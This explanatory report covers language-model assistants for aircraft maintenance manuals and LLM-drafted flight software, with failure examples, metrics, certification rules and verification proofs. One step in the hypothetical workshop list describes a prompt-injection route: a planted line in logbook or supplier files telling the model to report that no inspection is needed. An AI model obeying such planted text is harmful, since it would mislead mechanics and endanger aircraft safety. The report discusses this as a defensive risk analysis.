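In *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for the Cessna 172, a small aircraft that many flying schools use. The software stores each of the manual's 961 pages as an image, finds the five that best match a question, and gives them to the language model GPT-4.1, which writes an answer.

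One of their questions was how to remove an aircraft's VHF radio antenna. In the procedure on page 337 of the file, the mechanic sets the master switch to off, removes four screws and washers, and pulls the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect its cable. The software found page 338, which has a drawing of the antenna, and four other pages, but not page 337. The model then worked out a procedure from the drawings. It put disconnecting the cable before removing the screws and left out the master switch.

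The researchers tested only the software and did not study its use in a working hangar. The following steps are a hypothetical example of how the same question would be handled in a workshop with all the controls in place.

1. The mechanic signs in and selects the aircraft by serial number, and the software searches only the manual for that aircraft. The manual in the test covers models from 1996 onwards, so a mechanic who selected the wrong aircraft could get a correct answer for a different airplane.
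2. Version control restricts the search to the current revision. This fails if somebody has not yet loaded the latest change, and the answer will look just as official.
3. The prompt-injection defence admits only documents from the manufacturer and the airline's engineering department. If the search also covers logbook entries or suppliers' files, someone could plant a line telling the model to report that no inspection is necessary.
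4. Grounding supplies the five pages. Here it missed the right one by a single page. Software that also fetched the pages on either side of each match would have included 337, at the price of more text for the model to read.
5. The model has an instruction to refuse if the pages contain no written procedure. It may ignore this, since a labelled drawing of the right part gives it plenty to work with.
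6. Ordinary software checks the citations. The answer referred to Figure 203, which exists, so a check for real figures would pass it. A stricter check would require a matching sentence in the manual for every step, and would probably stop this answer.
7. The mechanic reviews the answer against the manual. If they open only the cited drawing, they will see an antenna, screws and a cable, all consistent with what they just read. They have to find the written procedure to notice the missing switch.
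8. The mechanic does the work. The wrong order would probably become obvious, because the manual has them pull the antenna away to get at the cable. Nothing about the job would reveal that they should have turned off the power.
9. The mechanic records the work, refers to the manual procedure they followed, and signs. The signature protects nobody if they copied the reference from the assistant without reading the procedure.
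10. The log keeps the question, the pages, the answer and the versions of everything involved. When someone eventually reports the error, the workshop can find every mechanic who received the same answer. That only helps if the log also records which aircraft they were working on.

Adversarial testing comes first. Testers who know about this failure would add more questions whose answer appears next to a drawing, and others about procedures that the manual does not contain.

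A good mechanic would most likely switch off the power out of habit. But if an assistant's errors are harmless only to readers who already know the answer, it is least safe for inexperienced mechanics, who would use it most.

### What the published tests measured

Few public tests of aviation assistants report how many answers were wrong. Most measure something close to it.

| Test | Design | Result |
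|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, all questions | 400 questions on the Cessna manual | 93.4% of correct pages in the top five, 69.0% in first place |
| Same test, cautions and safety notes | 100 of those questions | 94.5% in the top five, 77.5% in first place |
| Same test, diagrams | 100 of those questions | 84.0% in the top five, 47.3% in first place |
| *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval* | Questions on FAA maintenance documents, run on a small computer without a connection | Average fidelity score of 0.83, in about 4 to 10 seconds |
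| Dela Peña and colleagues | FAA defect reports, tested on the most recent fifth | Correct code in first place 50.9% of the time, in the top three 68.3% |

The Cessna retrieval test is the most informative of these. Its questions covered four parts of the manual and four kinds of information in equal numbers. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the questions. Two maintenance researchers and two certified mechanics then checked them and rewrote any that seemed unrealistic. The questions may still be easier than mechanics' real questions, because a model that has just read the manual tends to use the manual's words. A mechanic may ask about a "spacer" when the manufacturer calls the part a "washer", and this kind of mismatch is what makes keyword search frustrating.

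Ha and colleagues also compared 100 generated answers with reference answers and found an average similarity of 87.2%. This score measures how closely the words match in meaning, not the share of answers that were correct. In one example, the model gave exactly the right torque, 450 to 500 inch-pounds, but scored 86.6%, below the average. An answer with the wrong torque would probably score about the same because it would contain nearly all the same words.

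The fidelity score in *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management* has a different weakness. It measures how closely answers follow the passages the software retrieved, so an answer based on the wrong passage can still score highly.

*Evidence-Grounded Decision Support for Aircraft Line Maintenance* (Dela Peña, Clariza and Aballiar-Vista, 2026) describes a program that assigns a standard code to a short description of a fault. It classifies defects with a conventional text classifier, not a language model, but is relevant here because it handles uncertainty with a method called conformal prediction. The developers set aside 443 of their 4,430 reports and had the trained classifier score every possible code for each one. They could then choose a cut-off score that the correct code reached in about 400 of the 443. For a new report, the program lists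 every code above the cut-off, and a rule sends doubtful cases to a person.

The list was meant to contain the correct code 90% of the time. On the newest reports it did so 91.9% of the time, although the first choice was right only about half the time. The method assumes that new reports resemble the ones set aside, and performance tended to fall when the researchers tested the program on reports from maintenance stations it had not seen.

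A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of answers to score, so developers can't apply this method to it directly. They could apply it to the search step, and have the assistant refuse to answer when the search would have to return thirty pages to be reasonably sure of including the right one. Such an assistant would be unusual today. *AviationLMM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that aviation systems combining measured uncertainty, traceable evidence and auditable explanations "remain rare".

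A model can also refuse questions it should answer. *Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns questions into searches of an accident database. In one demonstration, a user asked for two accidents involving Boeing aircraft at Los Angeles. The search filtered for both conditions and returned two records, but the records did not show the manufacturer or the location, and the model replied that it could not answer. Mechanics who get many refusals like that will stop asking, or will learn to rephrase the question until the model answers.

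### How many wrong answers get past the reviewer

The number of wrong answers that people accept is

accepted errors = N × p × (1 − c)

where N is the number of answers, p the share that are wrong and c the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch. Suppose an airline's assistant gives 1,000 answers a day and 2% are wrong, which makes 20. If mechanics catch 90% of them, they accept two wrong answers a day. If they catch 60%, they accept eight. Over a year, that is the difference between 730 and 2,920.

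The supplier might then deliver a better model that is wrong only 1% of the time. If mechanics come to trust it and catch only 60% of its errors instead of 90%, they will accept four wrong answers a day, twice as many as before. They would have to catch at least 80% to keep that number from rising.

An error rate of 2% may also be too low. The Cessna software missed 6.6% of the correct pages. If every question had one correct page, about 66 answers in 1,000 would be based on the wrong material. The software would decline to answer some of those questions or guess correctly. If all 66 answers were wrong, mechanics would accept about seven a day at the higher catch rate and 26 at the lower one.

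The formula wrongly treats all errors as equally easy to catch. A mechanic will recognize that 5,000 inch-pounds is too much torque for a small screw, but may well not notice a missing caution.

### Better access to manuals against weaker checking

Ha and colleagues cite research that found mechanics spend 20 to 40% of their time looking for information. One job on an Airbus A320, involving a connector in the anti-skid brakes, required 62 sections of the manual and 11 other documents. Under time pressure, some mechanics start work without reading the procedure. An assistant that usually finds the right page in 12 seconds and drafts an answer in another five looks like an improvement on this. Ha and colleagues also cite an earlier assistant that cut search time by 98%.

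That evidence is about time, but Ha and colleagues did not measure how long mechanics take with and without their tool. A shorter search would not prove that mechanics make fewer mistakes, though they plausibly would, because the main reason for skipping the manual would be gone.

The case against is that people stop checking. On a conference panel that AIN reported on, Liotta said from experience that users double-check at first, and then "you get a little bit lazy because it's always right", until the person who receives the work finds the error. This is one executive's account, but it agrees with the automation-bias experiments described earlier. Aviation professionals also worry about a slower effect, that people will lose knowledge and skills as AI takes over tasks. This was among the concerns they raised in a survey that EASA published in 2025, in which they rated their acceptance of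 eight imagined AI applications at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one. A survey of opinions can't show that this loss will happen, but a mechanic who never has to search a manual unaided will surely know it less well.

Both effects are probably real, and which one is larger depends a lot on what the assistant displays. The assistant saves time mostly by finding the page, while most of the new risk comes from the generated answer, so a workshop could start with a tool that only finds pages. In the antenna example, the mechanic would have received a drawing with no instructions and had a good reason to turn back one page. The mechanic would lose some convenience, mainly on questions whose answers are spread over many sections, but generated summaries are also hardest to check for those questions.

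If the workshop wants generated answers, it should measure how often its mechanics catch wrong ones. Trainers can plant wrong answers in exercises, including fluent ones that leave out a caution, and count how many the mechanics notice. Twenty planted answers are too few for a precise estimate. If mechanics catch 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 99%. If they catch 90 of 100, it narrows to between 82% and 95%. The workshop should repeat the exercise after about six months, once the mechanics have got used to the assistant being right.

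## Checking flight software written with a language model

A language model can also help build flight software without running on an aircraft. Engineers can use one to draft requirements, code, tests, reviews and certification documents, and keep only the drafts they accept. The random sampling ends once the model has produced its text. If that text is the pitch law described at the start, the compiled program does the same arithmetic in every cycle, just as it would if an engineer had written it. An assessor therefore has to find out whether the manufacturer's checks would catch the model's mistakes, but not whether the model is repeatable or fast enough.

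### When a tool needs qualification

Engineers have long used programs to write and check other programs. Such a tool can put an error into flight software or miss one already there. Tool qualification provides evidence that developers can rely on a tool when nobody fully checks its output by other means. DO-178C sets out when a tool needs qualification, and a companion standard, DO-330, sets out what the developer must show. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts this method, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* follows the FAA's text as closely as practicable.

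Developers have to qualify a tool, Rapita Systems explains, if they use it to meet a DO-178C objective without verifying its output. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* gives the three criteria that decide how strict the qualification must be:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
2. The tool automates a verification activity and could miss an error, and developers use its result to justify dropping or reducing some other activity.
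3. The tool could miss an error within its intended use.

The criterion and the assurance level of the flight software together determine which of five tool qualification levels (TQL) applies, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
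| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A language model that writes flight code falls under criterion 1. One that reviews code in place of an engineer falls under criterion 3, or under criterion 2 if the company also drops some tests because of that review. The criteria fit less well when a model drafts requirements. A requirement isn't part of the airborne software, but a wrong one leads to wrong code and wrong tests.

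Nobody is likely to qualify a general-purpose language model to write level A code. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that the drafters of DO-330 adapted the text of DO-178 to tools. At TQL-1, the model's developers would therefore have to meet much the same traceability requirement that keeps its weights out of the aircraft. The practical alternative is to check everything the model writes.

EASA applied this rule to AI in September 2026. A tool may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

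The FAA holds companies responsible for their products and their evidence of compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created", so a manufacturer is still responsible for a bad test that a language model drafted. But the agency also points out that people already make mistakes in coding, testing and tracing requirements, and that language models might one day do this work with more assurance than people do by hand. In its 2024 roadmap, it ranked research on this as a high priority and planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI in preparing their documents.

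### A rate limiter drafted by a model

EASA's word "independently" matters most when one model writes both the code and the checks. Suppose an engineer gives a model the low-level requirement for the rate limiter in the earlier example: if the new command differs from the previous one by more than 0.6 degrees, output the previous command plus or minus 0.6 degrees.

That sentence is ambiguous. "The previous command" could mean the one the limiter last sent to the elevator or the one the control law last calculated. Only the command last sent satisfies the system requirement, which is that one false sensor reading must not cause an abrupt change in pitch. The model chooses the other meaning and writes this:

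```
change = new - last_calculated
if change > 0.6:        output = last_calculated + 0.6
else if change < -0.6:  output = last_calculated - 0.6
else:                   output = new
last_calculated = new
```

Now a false reading makes the control law calculate 8 degrees for a single cycle.

| Cycle | Control law calculates | Limiter should output | This code outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
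| 2 | 8.00 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 7.40 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The code limits the false command correctly when it arrives. One cycle later, when the reading is good again, the code subtracts 0.6 from the false 8 degrees and sends the elevator to 7.4, a jump of 5.81 degrees and almost ten times the limit. The flaw in the Qantas A330 also let bad data through just after the software had held it back.

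The engineer then asks the same model for tests and a formal specification, and the company runs its usual checks:

1. A coding-standard checker scans the code for forbidden constructs, such as careless conversions between number types, and finds none.
2. A reviewer compares the code with the low-level requirement. The code does what the sentence appears to ask, so a reviewer who reads "previous command" as the model did will approve it.
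3. The model's tests each set a previous command and a new one and run a single cycle. They cover a large rise, a large fall, a small change and a change of exactly 0.6. In a single cycle the two meanings of "previous command" give the same number, so every test passes.
4. The engineer asks for a longer test. The model works out the expected values from its own reading and puts 7.40 for cycle 3, so this test passes too.
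5. Coverage analysis shows that the tests ran every statement and took every decision both ways. Each decision has only one condition, so this also satisfies the level A measure.
6. A proof tool confirms that the code meets the specification, which the model wrote from the same reading.

The code passes every check because each one either compares it with the mistaken reading or doesn't test whether it serves its purpose. The code would have passed the four single-cycle tests even if a careful engineer had written those tests.

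An engineer who hasn't seen the code could catch the error by starting from the system requirement and specifying, for example, that no output may differ from the previous output by more than 0.6 degrees. A proof tool would fail to prove this and could return the sequence 0.99, 8.00, 1.01 as a counterexample. A three-cycle test with expected values worked out by hand would also catch the error. The engineer should then correct the requirement to say "the command last sent to the elevator", or the next programmer may make the same mistake.

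People misread requirements too, which is one reason level A software requires independent verification. A language model makes it much easier to get the code, tests and specification quickly from one source. Suppose a project has 1,000 requirements and the model misreads 1% of them. If it also writes the tests from those readings, all ten errors can pass. If a separate tester also misreads 1%, and the two make their mistakes independently, they will both misread only about 0.1 requirements on average. With a second language model as the tester, the number would probably be between these two. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program is a good reason not to assume independence.

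### What tests of generated code and documents found

Language models used to make many errors that a conventional tool could find. For *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for C++ code to calculate checksums, which detect corrupted data. The prompt required full compliance with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. A checking tool found 13 to 67 violations in each program, although no program was longer than 69 lines. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but did not compile. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data, and ChatGPT corrected another violation when Umer quoted the rule.

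Umer used GPT-4o and other models from the same period, with one prompt and one kind of program, so the counts can't be used to judge current models. These violations are the easiest errors to fix, because an engineer can run the checker on every draft and have the model repair the code until the checker finds no more violations.

Errors in specifying what the code should do are harder to find, even with a proof. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming exercises in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. When they used another team's method, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result had to be. For those, the checker had proved things like that the program would finish, but nothing general about the answer. The example in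 the other team's prompt had no such statement either, so the fault was mainly in how people had reported the success rate.

Vempaty and colleagues then used their own method, which ties every proof to a separate specification. On two benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. They show how a weak specification can cause this, using a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. A hidden test can also fail for other reasons, such as a fault in the test itself, so a failure does not always mean the specification was bad.

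A specification can also exclude the cases that matter. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code, gives an example in which a model wrote a precondition, the condition inputs must meet for a proof to apply. The precondition required a number to be less than a limit when the number could also equal it, so a proof would not have covered that valid case. An assessor should read the preconditions of a proof first. If the proof of a rate limiter assumes that every sensor reading is plausible, it doesn't cover the fault the limiter is there to handle.

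None of these exercises was flight software, so the percentages can't serve as error rates for a control law.

There is less evidence on certification documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models review assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptable for its intended use. Reviewers could use the help, since the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The models identified some real weaknesses, but they also invented material and gave advice too general to use. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. They tested models from 2025 or earlier on cases from healthcare, cars and computing, and current models may well do better.

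In *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework*, Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank (2025) describe a database of aviation rules they are building at the German Aerospace Center for language models to use. They noted that European guidance did not yet cover the use of AI in development for certification and that nobody had published open tests for aviation language models. EASA's 2026 statement on tools starts to fill the gap in guidance.

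### Proofs that Claude wrote for 123 libraries

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The libraries come from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail.

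OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains the method. Software converted the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the test program fail. The proofs take about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 processor instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

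Rocq, a conventional program, checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to read all its lines. Such a proof is about the best example of AI output that something else fully verifies. A manufacturer using one for flight software would have to trust the checker but not the model. If the proof replaced some of the tests, the checker would probably fall under criterion 2 and need TQL-4 for level A software. The FAA already recognises DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, so proofs have an established place in certification.

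According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that a test program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). They hold within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They generally do not establish that a library's answer is right. The faulty rate limiter could pass such a proof, because 7.40 is an ordinary number and the code returns it without crashing.

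Astrée's 2003 proof for the Airbus A340 had already given flight control software a similar guarantee. Claude's work matters more for its scale, since such proofs used to take experts years, and because it covers compiled code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports another proof about compiled code, which frontier models and human experts produced together. It covers everything a Linux process does while running one x86 program. A proof about compiled code holds even if the compiler has bugs, but a proof about source code may not.

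Proving that code is correct requires a definition of correct behavior. A published standard provides one for the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, and OpenNET reports that Claude proved the code conforms to it. A flight function has only the manufacturer's own requirements. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the difficult work moves to the specification, the model of the system and the assumptions. For example, the proof for the rate limiter was easy, but the result depended on what "previous" meant.

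Language models may help with that work too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs in which software breaks unstated rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. A manufacturer could have a model look for requirements that can be read in more than one way. The model would not need to be qualified for this if the manufacturer used its findings only as extra leads and kept every other check.

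A proof can also leave out part of the system that runs the program. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had a proof in Lean, another proof system. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a memory area) in the support code that Lean programs run on, which the proof had not covered. Developers of flight software therefore still need to test the finished program on the on-board computer.

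### Controls on the development process

Several language-model controls apply to this use, but they act on the manufacturer's development process. The finished rate limiter contains no model and receives no prompts.

Confidentiality comes first because a prompt may contain requirements, source code or part of a safety assessment, which leaves the company if an outside supplier runs the model. The manufacturer should decide in advance what engineers may send to a supplier, and run its own copy of a model for everything else. Copyright is also a concern, since the FAA warns that generated content may include copyrighted work that the company has no licence to use.

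The manufacturer should also record the model version, its settings, the prompt, the output and the person who accepted it. The same prompt may produce different code next time, so the accepted file itself has to go under version control. If the rate limiter fails a late test, engineers can use these records to find every other function that the same model drafted from a requirement containing the words "previous command".

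Version records matter even more for a tool that the company has qualified. The FAA expects developers to analyse the effect of any change to such a tool or its operating environment. They can't do that for a hosted model if the supplier updates it without telling them.

To keep the review independent, someone other than the engineer who prompted the model should work out the expected test results from the requirements, preferably before seeing the code. Reviewers of generated code may stop checking carefully, as mechanics using a maintenance assistant might. To measure this, the company could plant the faulty rate limiter among correct functions and count how many reviewers test a third cycle.
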